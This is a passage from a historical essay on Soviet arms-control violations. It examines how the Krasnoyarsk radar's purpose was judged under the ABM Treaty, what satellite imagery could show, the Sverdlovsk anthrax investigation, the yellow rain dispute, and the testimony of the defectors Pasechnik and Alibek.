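In its own records as well as abroad, the Soviet government classed Yeniseysk as a space-tracking station, which would have exempted it under Agreed Statement F. It designated the station OS-3, while early-warning stations had designations beginning with RO. OS-1 and OS-2 were Mishelevka and Balkhash, where the Soviet Union had built real space-surveillance radars in the 1960s. The name is weak evidence of the radar's purpose, however, because both of the older sites also had early-warning radars.

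After American analysts identified the radar in July 1983, the United States raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for questions about compliance. In Gertz's account of the exchange, the American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked for construction to stop while the two sides discussed it. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge "groundless". Starodubov said the radar would track objects in space, particularly Soviet crewed spacecraft during their flights and landings. He added that it would help check whether each side was keeping its obligations in space, which also claimed Statement F's exemption for monitoring compliance.

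The claim was partly true. In the early 1970s, Soviet planners wanted every large radar to contribute to space surveillance, and Podvig has no doubt that the Yeniseysk radar would have done so. The United States used its own Pave Paws early-warning radars to track satellites. Statement F did not specify whether a radar qualified for the exemption if space tracking was only one of its uses. Podvig argues that the Yeniseysk station should count as an early-warning radar because it was the same type as the radars at Pechora and Gabala. Otherwise either side could have put an early-warning radar anywhere by also using it to track satellites, and Article VI(b) would have restricted very little.

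### What the power limit could settle

Podvig gives the transmitting antenna of a Daryal as 30 metres by 40. An antenna that size would reach Statement F's ceiling of three million watt-square metres at a mean power of 2,500 watts. The National Photographic Interpretation Center measured a somewhat larger transmitter face, 45 metres by 37, or 1,665 square metres, which lowers the threshold to about 1,800 watts. Using the area of the receiving antenna, which was 80 metres by 80, would lower it to about 470 watts. Podvig's figure for the transmitter is the most favourable to the Soviet side because it gives the highest threshold.

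The radar's actual power was far higher. The Mints Radiotechnical Institute in Moscow, which designed it, says the original Daryal had 1,260 transmitting modules of 300 kilowatts each, or 378 megawatts in all. The Daryal-U had half as many, for a total of 189 megawatts. These must be peak figures for when the radar is sending a pulse, since few power stations could supply that much continuously. The treaty counted mean power, which is the peak multiplied by the fraction of time spent transmitting. To keep its mean power within 2,500 watts, the Krasnoyarsk radar could have transmitted for only about 13 millionths of a second in every second.

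Suppose that it transmitted for a thousandth of the time, which is probably low for an early-warning radar. Its mean power would be 189,000 watts:

189,000 watts × 1,200 m² ≈ 227 million watt-square metres

That is about 75 times the ceiling. If the peak were only 50 megawatts, the result would still be 20 times the ceiling.

None of this proved a Soviet violation, because the ceiling did not apply to space-tracking radars. A Soviet negotiator could accept every number above and reply that tracking small objects in orbit requires a powerful radar. The calculation did narrow the possible defences, because a radar this powerful, outside any permitted missile-defence site or test range and facing inland, was lawful only if it tracked space objects or monitored compliance. The two governments were left arguing about the radar's purpose, which they could not settle by calculating its power.

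### Testing the claim

American analysts instead compared the radar with others whose uses they knew. The National Photographic Interpretation Center found that its transmitter was the same height and length as the one at Sary-Shagan, the Daryal site near Balkhash, and that its receiver was on course to match those at Pechora and Gabala. The Pechora transmitter was taller, at 56 metres against 37, but otherwise looked similar. According to the American rebuttal that Gertz quotes, the Soviet side had identified other radars of this design as early-warning radars.

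The Center also looked at how far each antenna leaned back from vertical, which affects which part of the sky it can search.

| Radar | Purpose, in the Center's judgement | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Pechora, Gabala and Sary-Shagan | Early warning | 20° |
| Krasnoyarsk | Early warning | 20° |
| Hen House, early-warning version | Early warning | 20° |
| Hen House, satellite version | Satellite tracking | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, used together |
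| Dog House and Cat House, near Moscow | Managing missile defence | 25° |
| Pushkino, near Moscow | Guiding interceptors | 30° on all four sides |

A Hen House antenna tilted at 20 degrees could follow approaching warheads from the horizon to about 65 degrees above it. Satellites also pass overhead, so the satellite-tracking version used several antennas at different angles to cover the whole sky. Krasnoyarsk had a single receiving face at the early-warning angle. It could have tracked many satellites, but an engineer designing a station mainly for that purpose would probably have chosen a different design.

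The direction the radar faced was even harder to explain. Starodubov had said that the radar would follow crewed flights, but Soviet crews took off from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan and landed in the same republic. Kazakhstan lay south-west of the radar, which faced north-east. Ellis told him that the radar could not monitor the launch, entry into orbit or landing of current Soviet crewed spacecraft. The American report added that it would not improve existing coverage of space flights, even for orbits inclined at up to 70 degrees to the equator. It would, however, fill the gap in Soviet early warning. The physicist Michael Lewis reached the same conclusion independently of the classified report. His April 1985 article in *The Christian Science Monitor*, *Krasnoyarsk radar*, describes the orientation as ideal for closing the gap and not very useful for satellites.

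One American argument was weaker. Gertz quotes Robert Jastrow, a space scientist, who said that the radar could not track launches because the Soviet space centre was hundreds of miles east of the radar, but the centre, at Tyuratam, is well to the west of it.

Some experts were less certain than the Reagan administration. British officials asked the Americans for their intelligence and in January 1985 submitted a preliminary report, which called the space-tracking explanation "plausible", according to Gelb. Some American analysts agreed that they could not rule it out, since the radar's location might suit satellites that the Soviet Union planned to launch later. Yet these British and American sceptics thought that early warning was the most likely purpose. The radar could be useful for tracking satellites, but the evidence suggested that this was not its main purpose. By 1985 the sceptics'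 disagreement with the administration was largely about how much proof an accusation needed.

### Katayev's note

Soviet officials privately knew that the accusation was correct. Vitaly Katayev was a senior adviser to the Central Committee's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. His collection of official papers and notes is the main new source for Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, a study of the Soviet response to President Reagan's missile defence programme.

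In a reference note of 24 December 1986, Katayev wrote that the radar's construction "indeed contradicts the Article 6B of the ABM Treaty". He explained that the treaty required the antenna to face outward, but it faced the interior to cover a missile threat from the north-east. He also recorded that Soviet officials had told the Americans many times that the station was for monitoring space, and that the Americans disputed this, but he did not endorse the Soviet explanation.

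Katayev's note is better evidence than a public statement would be, because he was writing for colleagues and gained nothing by conceding the point. It also shows the radar's purpose more directly than any photograph could. It doesn't show who understood the problem in 1979, when the government approved the site, though the manufacturers' alternative proposals and the OS-3 designation suggest that some people did. The Soviet government did not publicly admit the breach until 1989, almost three years after Katayev's note.

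### Early warning or missile defence?

American officials also disagreed about whether the radar was meant for battle management, which means tracking incoming warheads and directing interceptors at them. Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Gelb that senior officials all called the radar a violation but that experts differed over battle management. Either use would have been illegal, since the treaty also confined missile-defence radars to a few permitted places, but the military consequences were very different. An early-warning radar in the wrong place gave the Soviet Union a somewhat cheaper warning network, while a battle-management radar could have been the first part of the nationwide defence that the treaty existed to prevent.

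The Pentagon's case rested largely on the years it takes to build a large radar. A government that already had one could add interceptors and smaller radars later. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, said that such radars "constitute the foundation for any system" of territorial defence. Officials also pointed out that Krasnoyarsk was near Soviet missile fields, and asked why anyone would build a warning radar inland and lose six minutes of warning. Earlier Soviet radars lent the suspicion some support. Podvig thinks the first early-warning radars, at Olenegorsk and Skrunda, served mainly to alert the missile defences around Moscow.

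The sceptics replied that the radar had no interceptors nearby and no protection against attack. Administration officials answered that the Soviet Union could add protection later, and that the radar could pass tracking data to other radars closer to the interceptors. Both were possible, but they depended on equipment that nobody had seen at Krasnoyarsk.

The radar's long wavelength also made it poorly suited to aiming. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. Podvig gives a Daryal's wavelength as 1.5 to 2 metres and its receiver as 80 metres across, so its beam would be about 40 to 50 kilometres wide at a range of 2,000 kilometres. The Pushkino radar, which the Soviet Union did build for missile defence, had a wavelength of about a centimetre and a receiver 16 metres across, so its beam would be little more than one kilometre wide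 at the same range. Radars can locate a target more finely than the width of their beam, but Krasnoyarsk would have started from a much coarser measurement, and at best could have supplied a target's approximate position to a more precise radar.

The CIA gave its fullest public assessment of the radar in a written answer from Robert Gates, its deputy director for intelligence, to Senator William Proxmire. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported it that January. Gates wrote that such radars were large fixed targets, open to direct attack and to blackout, the disruption of radar signals by nuclear explosions, and that a defence relying on a few of them might not be worth having. He acknowledged that analysts disagreed about whether the radar suited battle management, and said the agency remained concerned about the Soviet Union's potential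 to deploy a widespread defence. His colleague Lawrence Gershwin had told Congress that the radar could feed data to a missile defence, but that this did not mean the Soviet Union intended to build one nationwide.

Podvig's later work in Katayev's papers gives some idea of those intentions. In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved a large missile-defence research and development programme in reply to Reagan's. It aimed to have the technology ready by 1995 in case a multi-layered defence became necessary, but made no commitment to deploy one. American officials were therefore warning of an approaching nationwide defence when the Soviet leadership had not decided to build it. The papers leave some room for doubt, because in 1978, a year before approving the radar, the government had approved two missile-defence systems for development. One was to protect "main administrative centers and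 military objects", which sounds wider than Moscow. The 1985 decision also doesn't show what planners hoped for in 1979.

Lewis offered an explanation between the two. He thought the radar might help protect Soviet land-based missiles, which carried about three-quarters of the country's strategic warheads, though it could not protect cities. Failing that, it might give the Soviet Union enough warning to launch those missiles before American warheads arrived, in which case it would have served as an early-warning radar.

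Early warning remains the better explanation because it accounts for the radar's design, tilt, direction and place in the 1979 plan. Katayev also gave it as the reason in a document he did not write for foreigners. The lost six minutes are weaker evidence against it than American officials supposed. Podvig found that Soviet planners mainly wanted to detect a large attack that could destroy their ability to retaliate, and did not insist on covering every launch area. They may have thought sixteen minutes was good enough for an unlikely attack from the Pacific.

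Russia's later choices fit this reading too. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, which ended the restriction on where such radars could stand. In the following decade Russia built a new early-warning radar at Yeniseysk, facing nearly the same sector as the old one, and put it on combat duty in December 2017.

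## What outsiders could see: satellite photographs and the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

American analysts first noticed the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983, in photographs from a spy satellite. They don't seem to have had a tip. *Soviet SALT Cheating*, a short paper published on 5 August 1983 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, attributed the discovery to a "routine sweep" of the eastern Soviet Union. The public learned of the radar within weeks of the government, because the columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak wrote about it in the *New York Post* on 27 July.

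Construction was well advanced by then. According to the Los Angeles Times, the analysts concluded that work had been going on for several years and that planning must have started at least five years earlier, in 1978 or before. The Soviet government approved the site in September 1979, but the Defence Ministry and the manufacturers had argued over sites before that, so the two dates are compatible. The estimate was a good one, given that the analysts had only photographs. The radar stayed secret for a little under four years after the government approved the site.

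### What the photographs established

The photographs showed the radar's location and the direction it faced, both of which Article VI(b) restricted. The site was so far inland that no likely measurement error could have placed it on the periphery. Even if an analyst had misjudged the antenna's angle by ten degrees, it would still have appeared to face across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory.

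The radar's design was also recognisable. Less than a month after the discovery, the Heritage Foundation called it almost identical to the radars at Pechora and Lyaki (the Azerbaijani site that Podvig calls Gabala). The government's later measurements supported the comparison.

Newspapers were less careful about the radar's size. The Los Angeles Times described it as ten storeys tall in 1985 and thirty in a 1987 editorial, while Gertz gave 22. The measured heights explain some of the differences. The receiver building was 86 metres high, which is 22 storeys at just under four metres each or 30 at just under three. The transmitter face was 37 metres high, or about ten storeys. The reporters may have been describing different buildings.

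The photographs did not settle the radar's purpose, which Soviet officials said was to track spacecraft.

### Why nobody saw it sooner

The Los Angeles Times blamed cloud and the long Arctic night for the delay. The Arctic night is a weak explanation, because Yeniseysk lies at about 58 degrees north, roughly level with the northern tip of Scotland and well south of the Arctic Circle. Even in late December the sun is up for around six hours. Winter light would have made photography harder, but only for part of each year.

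Cloud was a more serious obstacle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ups and Downs of Space Radars* quotes a 1970s defence official complaining that "the weather in the Soviet Union is crappy all the time", and adds that getting a satellite photograph of a particular target could take years. American engineers had therefore looked into radar satellites, which can produce images through cloud.

Still, cloud alone is unlikely to explain why the site was missed for several years. Suppose cloud hid the site on four passes out of five, independently each time. The chance of missing it on ten passes in a row would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, and on twenty about 1 per cent. Real weather comes in long spells, so the true figures would be higher, but a satellite that kept returning should eventually have got a clear view.

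The Americans did have a satellite suited to searching, the HEXAGON. According to The Space Review, it could photograph the whole Soviet landmass in a few weeks, in enough detail to show objects about half a metre across. Analysts compared the pictures with those from the previous mission and looked for anything new. The satellite recorded on film and sent it back in capsules, so nobody on the ground saw a picture until a full capsule had come down.

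Recognising the radar may therefore have been the harder part. A cleared site with foundations, in a region with railways and industry, could have been the start of almost anything, and it would have begun to look like a radar only when the large sloping faces went up. Analysts also had more reason to look for new early-warning radars on the coasts, where the treaty allowed them, than in the middle of Siberia. This is inference. An American archive may well hold a clear photograph from 1981 that somebody failed to understand.

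Construction, however, tends to become easier to identify as it proceeds. Kosta Tsipis, a physicist at MIT, gave an example in the April 1987 issue of *Discover* (the article is in the CIA's declassified files). In 1973 American satellites spotted what looked like silos for a powerful new missile in northern Siberia, which would have broken an agreement signed the year before. The Nixon administration complained, and the Soviet side told it to keep watching. As work continued, the holes turned out to be underground command posts, which the agreement permitted. At Krasnoyarsk, further building strengthened the suspicion of a violation, because each new stage made the structure look more like the radars at Pechora and Gabala.

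### A picture anyone could buy

For almost four years, people outside government had no photographs of their own to check, so they had to take the American description of the radar on trust. Some were reluctant to, because Reagan wanted to build a missile defence that the ABM Treaty stood in the way of. Gertz reported that critics suspected Reagan's officials of complaining about Soviet violations to build a case for loosening the treaty. The government could still have been telling the truth, even with that motive.

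In April 1987, *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a satellite picture of the Krasnoyarsk radar from Space Media Network, a commercial company in Sweden. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987), a column of news briefs, reported that the picture "appeared to confirm" the American charge. ABC News used a satellite picture of the radar the same month, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Commercial Newsgathering From Space* (1987), a study for the U.S. Congress.

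Commercial satellite pictures were crude by military standards. SPOT, a French satellite launched in 1986, took black-and-white images in which each pixel covered ten metres of ground. Pixels in images from the American Landsat satellites covered thirty metres at best. American spy satellites could reportedly pick out objects ten centimetres across, a resolution about a hundred times finer than SPOT's in each direction.

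Krasnoyarsk was large enough for this not to matter much. Gertz gives the dimensions of the radar complex as 479 feet by 288, or about 146 metres by 88. On a SPOT image that comes to some 15 pixels by 9. An error of one pixel at the end of the long side would throw off its direction by only about four degrees:

arctan(10 m ÷ 146 m) ≈ 4°

A buyer could therefore locate the building and measure its alignment well enough to test the American claim. The outline alone would not show which long side was the front, so the buyer would also have needed to study the shadows. Individual antenna elements were far too small to see.

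The picture independently confirmed the radar's location and alignment, which the two governments already agreed on. Their dispute was over its purpose. A 1989 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *When Satellites Look Down on Us*, suggested that SPOT images may have helped bring about a visit to the site by members of Congress in September 1987. Perhaps they did, but the article gives no evidence, and the Soviet government had its own strong reason to allow the visit, because it wanted to rescue the treaty, which stood in the way of Reagan's missile defence.

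Satellite images also take expertise to interpret. At an Office of Technology Assessment workshop, one participant criticised the television networks for reporting from satellite images that two reactors were on fire at Chernobyl in 1986, when only one was. He said any competent analyst would have looked for the warm water that a second reactor discharges into its cooling pond. Another participant replied that this was easy to say afterwards, because an editor doesn't know in advance whether he will need an expert on reactors or on forests. Krasnoyarsk was easier because journalists knew what they were looking for, and they knew from the treaty which features to check.

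### The biological sites from above

Satellites photographed the biological sites too, and American analysts had suspected several of them for years. In September 1975, six months after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, William Beecher reported in the *Boston Globe* that American intelligence had found possible biological weapons plants in the Soviet Union. He mentioned features including very tall incinerator stacks and refrigerated storage bunkers. The suspicion was reasonable, because a laboratory that infects animals has to burn the carcasses, and cold storage keeps microbes alive.

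Vaccine institutes also infect animals, burn carcasses and keep microbes cold, so signs of these activities were weak evidence of a weapons plant. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country has ten weapons plants and two hundred ordinary microbiological ones. The odds against any given plant being a weapons plant are then 20 to 1. If all the weapons plants and 80 per cent of the ordinary ones have a cold store, seeing a cold store lowers those odds by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, to 16 to 1. Seeing four independent features of this kind would lower them to about 8 to 1.

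Analysts could better identify a weapons plant by a feature that almost no civilian plant has, such as military ownership, and this clue shaped what Western governments believed. The Defense Intelligence Agency's public booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) concentrated on installations that the Soviet Defence Ministry had set up and controlled, and singled out the one at Sverdlovsk. The analysts were right about Sverdlovsk, but their best clue worked only for places that looked military, and Biopreparat's managers had gone to great trouble to make its institutes look civilian.

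An open-air test range is harder to disguise as a pharmaceutical business. According to Zilinskas, the range on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea was fully operational by 1936, closed during the Second World War and reopened in the 1950s. From then on it was the Soviet Union's only site for realistic outdoor tests. But the army tested protective equipment there as well as weapons, and the Convention permits protective work. Someone who saw men in masks on the island from above could not have told which they were testing.

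*Secrets for Sale* (Dehqanzada and Florini, 2000) notes that a satellite can detect a large movement of troops but not what they intend to do, and a mass grave but not who is buried in it. Analysts need other information to interpret the images. Satellites reveal even less about a fermenter inside a building, because the roof hides the fermenter itself.

Waiting for construction to finish would not have helped either, because a vaccine factory and a factory with a wartime role in weapons production can look the same for as long as they stand. Waiting had helped with the supposed missile silos of 1973 because the finished holes looked different from silos. At Stepnogorsk, a satellite would have shown a biotechnology complex with a well-guarded annexe.

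Earlier Western knowledge of the Soviet programme had come mostly from people. Zilinskas recounts that during the Second World War two German intelligence officers, Walter Hirsch and Heinrich Kliewe, collected what Soviet prisoners of war knew about chemical and biological weapons. American forces captured both men in 1945 and obtained their findings. According to Kliewe's information, three institutes around Moscow and four around Leningrad were taking part. Some of what the prisoners said was wrong, and by the 1970s the information was three decades old, but they had at least been able to describe what went on inside a building.

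### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The best physical evidence came from an accident. In April 1979 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), an industrial city of over a million in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, stood nearby. It belonged to the Defence Ministry, not Biopreparat, so even investigators who fully explained the outbreak would have been led to the army's laboratories and learned nothing about Biopreparat's nominally civilian institutes.

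Rumours of the outbreak reached the West through the Russian émigré press within a year. In March 1980, during the Convention's first review conference in Geneva, the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials answered that the outbreak was natural and came from tainted meat.

#### Why the meat story was believable

In 1988 Soviet physicians led by Pyotr Burgasov, a former deputy health minister, presented a more detailed version of the official account to scientists in the United States. They said that contaminated feed had infected livestock, and that owners had slaughtered sick animals and sold the meat privately. By their count, 79 of the 96 patients had the intestinal form of anthrax, which people get from eating infected meat, and 64 of those 79 died. The other 17 had the skin form and recovered.

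Several Western scientists found this plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who had advised the American government on the outbreak in 1980. They had decent reasons. Anthrax was a familiar disease of livestock in the Urals, and people can catch it from meat. Some of the visiting doctors had treated the patients themselves, and they brought autopsy photographs that showed damaged intestines.

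The timing of the cases also seemed to support the meat explanation. New patients kept falling ill for about six weeks. Many experts expected people who had breathed in a single cloud of spores to sicken within days, whereas families could go on eating bad meat from their larders for weeks. Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s had shown that spores can lie dormant in the lungs for weeks, but this evidence was easy to overlook. Some early American reports gave a death toll of a thousand, which made the careful Soviet figures look more trustworthy.

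The Soviet doctors' total of 64 deaths was nearly right. A false explanation with mostly accurate numbers is hard for an outsider to disprove, because checking the numbers makes it more credible. The KGB had also taken hospital records, so nobody abroad could compare the doctors' account with the original documents.

#### The investigation

Meselson kept asking for permission to visit Sverdlovsk and got it only after the Soviet Union collapsed. He went with a team in June 1992 and again in August 1993. The team published its findings in *Science* in November 1994 as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*.

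Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had saved much of the medical evidence. They had carried out autopsies on 42 of the victims in 1979 and hidden tissue samples and notes from the KGB. In 1993 they and two colleagues described the cases in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. All 42 had severe bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, which is typical of inhaled anthrax. Most also had intestinal damage, because the infection had spread through the blood. The photographs that Western scientists saw in 1988 could therefore have been genuine and still have misled them.

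The *Science* study examined where the victims had been. The researchers started from an official list of people who had died and added information from grave markers, hospital records and the pathologists' notes. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist on the team, led interviews with survivors and the families of the dead about where each person had lived and worked that April. The team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died and 11 had survived.

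A map of the patients' probable daytime locations showed most of them in a narrow strip that ran south-east from Compound 19 for about four kilometres, to the edge of the city. A map of their homes would have shown a more scattered pattern, because some victims worked in the strip but lived elsewhere. Several others had come into the area for army reservist training at a neighbouring base, in a week that began on Monday 2 April.

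Sheep and cows also died of anthrax farther out, in six villages south-east of the compound. All six villages lay close to the same axis, the furthest about 50 kilometres away.

The team obtained weather records from the city's airport. On 2 April the wind had blown steadily along the strip, from the compound towards the southern suburbs and the villages. It rarely blew from that direction during the rest of the month. The first patients fell ill on 4 April. The wind records and the timing of the illnesses fitted a single escape of spores from the compound during the day on 2 April.

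Bad meat could have produced this pattern only through a series of coincidences. Its buyers would have had to fall along a straight line leading away from a military laboratory, in the direction the wind blew on one particular Monday. The patients' ages also counted against meat, since none was younger than 24 and children eat the same meals as their parents. The airborne explanation has a similar problem, because children in the strip must have breathed the same air as adults. The investigators could not fully explain this, though adults may be more susceptible. The missing child cases don't outweigh the evidence from the map, the wind and the autopsies.

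The study proved that anthrax spores released into the air from Compound 19 caused the outbreak, but not what the staff were working on. An accident at a vaccine laboratory could have produced the same strip of cases on the map. To show a breach of the Convention, an investigator also needed evidence of the work's purpose. Boris Yeltsin, the Communist Party's chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, supplied some in a newspaper interview in May 1992, when he said that military work had caused the outbreak.

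#### What the genes added

In 1998 Paul Jackson and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American government laboratory, examined preserved tissue from eleven victims and reported traces of DNA from at least four strains of anthrax. An infected herd would normally carry one strain, so the mixture suggested that the anthrax came from a laboratory rather than from meat. However, the team examined only a small stretch of the bacterium's DNA, and the tissue had been in preservative for almost twenty years.

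In 2016 Jason Sahl, Paul Keim and colleagues published in the journal *mBio* draft genomes of the anthrax bacterium from two of the victims. The bacterium belonged to a group that includes a strain Soviet manufacturers used to make a livestock vaccine. The researchers looked for signs of genetic engineering, such as added resistance to antibiotics, but found none, and the bacterium was apparently an ordinary Russian strain.

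The genome alone is weak evidence about the source of the outbreak, so it should not be read in the Soviet government's favour. A military plant would probably have had an ordinary strain in 1979, as would a sick cow. The expanded programme aimed to modify microbes, but its existing stockpiles still consisted of unmodified strains as late as 1990, according to Leitenberg. The map and the wind records remain stronger evidence of the source.

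### Yellow rain

While scientists were arguing about Sverdlovsk, the United States made a second accusation, which now looks much weaker than the first. In September 1981 the Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced in West Berlin that there was physical evidence of toxin warfare in South-East Asia. The US government claimed that the Soviet Union had supplied its allies in Laos and Cambodia with poisons made by certain moulds. The Convention covers toxins as well as microbes, so the United States was again accusing the Soviet Union of breaking it.

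The accusation rested on testimony from refugees and laboratory tests of samples. The refugees, many of them Hmong people from the hills of Laos, said that aircraft had released a yellow substance, known as yellow rain, and that people and animals then fell ill. A university laboratory in Minnesota found mould toxins in a few samples, the first of them a leaf and stem from Cambodia.

Meselson and others examined the yellow spots under a microscope and found that they were full of pollen. Thomas Seeley, a biologist who studied bees, recognised the spots as the droppings of wild Asian honeybees, which fly out of their nests in large numbers and defecate together. The pollen had lost its protein, as it does when bees digest it. In 1984 Seeley and Meselson travelled to Thailand and stood under one of these showers.

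American officials replied that the Soviet Union might have mixed pollen into the weapon to make it stick in the lungs. That was possible, but it did not explain why anyone would use pollen that bees had already eaten. British government chemists tested samples and found no toxins, and the U.S. Army's own laboratory tested dozens more and could not reproduce the Minnesota results. Interviewers who went back to the refugees found that some had not witnessed the attacks they had described. In 1987 Julian Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson described all this in a *Foreign Policy* article titled *Yellow Rain: The Story Collapses*.

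Not everyone accepts that the charge collapsed, and the American government has never withdrawn it. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reviewed declassified records for a 2007 article in *Politics and the Life Sciences* and argued that the evidence as a whole still favoured some kind of attack. Bee droppings explain the spots but not every illness that the refugees reported, and some villagers may have been attacked with other chemicals. But the claim about Soviet toxins depended on laboratory results that other laboratories could not reproduce.

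In a January 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration combined the two accusations in a single finding, that the Soviet Union had kept an offensive biological weapons programme and had helped its allies to use toxins. The first claim was true, but a reader who had followed the bee research had good reason to doubt the second. The same officials vouched for both, using intelligence that the public could not see. This gave scientists less reason to defer to the government, though the damage is hard to measure because the meat story had persuaded some of them on its own merits.

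Leitenberg writes that, starting in 1949, the Soviet Union spent decades falsely accusing the United States of using biological weapons around the world, most famously in the Korean War. To someone without access to secret intelligence, the American accusation could look like similar propaganda from the other side.

The radar charge held up much better over the same period. By early 1985 the administration had accused Moscow of 14 arms control violations, graded from certain to questionable, and its officials considered Krasnoyarsk the clearest, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some of the administration's firmest critics agreed. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by the arms control scholar Michael Krepon, names several supporters of arms control who publicly rejected the Soviet explanation. They included Paul Warnke, President Carter's first arms control director, and Gerard Smith,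 who had led the American delegation that negotiated the ABM Treaty. They could compare the treaty's wording with the radar's location, which nobody disputed. Scientists who wanted to check the Sverdlovsk charge needed autopsy notes, interviews with families and a weather log, which they could not collect until 1992.

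## What the defectors revealed and why none came sooner

By the late 1980s, British defence intelligence firmly believed that the Soviet Union had a substantial secret biological weapons programme. Christopher Davis, who worked there from 1987 to 1996, says in the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis* that analysts knew much of the programme's outline but few details, and little about the weapons themselves. He also says that academic critics had spent years casting doubt on their conclusions.

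### Vladimir Pasechnik

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, walked into the British embassy in Paris. He had slipped away from his KGB minder, according to his obituary in The Times, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001). British officials took him to London and questioned him for months.

Pasechnik trained as a physicist. In 1974 the Defence Ministry offered him his own laboratory in Leningrad, with an unlimited budget and the freedom to recruit 400 of the country's best scientists (Wright 2001, *Vladimir Pasechnik*). He later said he had thought the job was civilian and understood its purpose only once the laboratory was running. His Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations worked mainly on equipment and processes, because safety rules kept the most dangerous microbes out of the city. That work probably gave him a wider view of the programme than most directors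 had. Biopreparat planned to install some of his institute's machinery at all its production plants, so he must have known something about what those plants were for.

Pasechnik told the British that the network had been running since the early 1970s, that its civilian institutes were a front, and that it was trying to make microbes such as plague more effective as weapons. Analysts had been arguing over whether any Soviet programme was tactical (for use on the battlefield) or strategic (capable of deciding a whole war). His information pointed to a strategic programme, with plague and smallpox among the agents meant for use against large civilian populations.

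Western officials were cautious at first, Wright says, because they knew little about Pasechnik. They could compare his story with the fragments of information they already had, and Davis says that it bore them out. That agreement was limited evidence, since a fabricator could also have told the analysts what they already believed. But Pasechnik described a bigger programme than they had expected, and he could answer detailed questions about it for months. By April 1990 his account had persuaded the American president and the British prime minister to authorise a formal protest to Moscow.

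Stronger confirmation came in 1992, when Ken Alibek, who had held a higher position than Pasechnik, defected and told a similar story. Another defector from Pasechnik's institute came forward that year, according to CISSM.

Something Pasechnik said in his debriefing also led officials to rediscover the disinformation that the FBI and the U.S. Army had fed to Soviet intelligence until 1971. The CIA then studied what Soviet leaders had believed about American biological weapons after Nixon renounced them.

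A few weeks after Pasechnik vanished, Biopreparat's managers and the KGB met in Moscow to limit the damage. They agreed to destroy everything at his institute related to secret military work and to make the institute civilian in fact as well as in name (Alibek and Handelman, *Biohazard*, 1999). The programme therefore lost one of its main institutes, but the defection also led to the destruction of physical evidence that could have backed up Pasechnik's story.

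### Ken Alibek

Alibek worked in Biopreparat for seventeen years and became its first deputy chief in 1988. He left for the United States with his family in the autumn of 1992, around the time Russia formally admitted the violation, so his testimony did little to bring about the admission. It mattered more as an addition to Pasechnik's account.

Unlike Pasechnik, who had run one institute, Alibek had seen the plans for all of them. He reported that the last five-year plan from the Military-Industrial Commission listed nearly three hundred projects. From 1988 he was also in charge of preparing Biopreparat's sites for foreign inspectors. A special task force received the equivalent of $400,000 to make the organisation look civilian. It drew up blueprints for a fictional biodefence plant, complete with government orders, to explain why Soviet sites had tens of thousands of square metres of high-containment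 space. This evidence is hard to reconcile with a misunderstanding of what the Convention allowed.

Some of Alibek's later claims are less secure. *Biohazard* opens with a meeting at army headquarters in the winter of 1988, where a general tells him of a decision to arm the SS-18 intercontinental missile with biological agents. According to the book, nobody had considered using these missiles that way before. Milton Leitenberg rejects the story in his slides for CISSM. He writes that Alibek did not mention such a weapon in his debriefings and that American intelligence does not believe it existed. According to Leitenberg, Soviet engineers had started on the idea in the 1970s but got stuck and never finished.

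Davis seems to have been less sceptical. When his interviewer assumed that the Soviet Union could put living microbes on an intercontinental missile, Davis called it an incredible achievement. But Alibek's silence in the debriefings is strong evidence against the claim, because American officials would almost certainly have asked him how the weapons were supposed to reach America. Alibek also doesn't claim to have seen a finished weapon. He describes a discussion and some calculations, so he may have been remembering a real meeting about a missile warhead that nobody ever built.

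He also said that Soviet scientists had tried to combine smallpox with genes from other viruses. CISSM lists a project called Chimera with this general aim, which makes the attempt credible. Davis placed the work at the very edge of the programme, beyond the weapons it had or was developing. Neither Davis nor CISSM gives evidence that it produced a usable weapon.

Alibek made a smaller error about Sverdlovsk. The date he gave for the anthrax accident doesn't match the one that Guillemin and her colleagues had established, as Guillemin and Perutz (2001) discuss in an exchange of letters in *The New York Review of Books*. Perutz, who had written about Alibek's book, added that doubts about Alibek's truthfulness had made him wonder whether the programme was really so large. British officials familiar with it told him that it was even larger than the book described.

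Alibek's errors and doubtful claims mostly concern matters outside his job. He did not command missiles, and he seems to have heard about the Sverdlovsk accident from colleagues. Other witnesses largely confirm his account of the laboratories and factories he managed.

### What neither man could know

Neither defector could say what the weapons were for. The three colonels at the 1988 meeting belonged to a General Staff unit responsible for arming bombers and missiles with Biopreparat's products. Alibek had spent more than a decade developing those products but had never met anyone from that unit. He didn't ask the colonels which cities they had in mind, and they didn't tell him.

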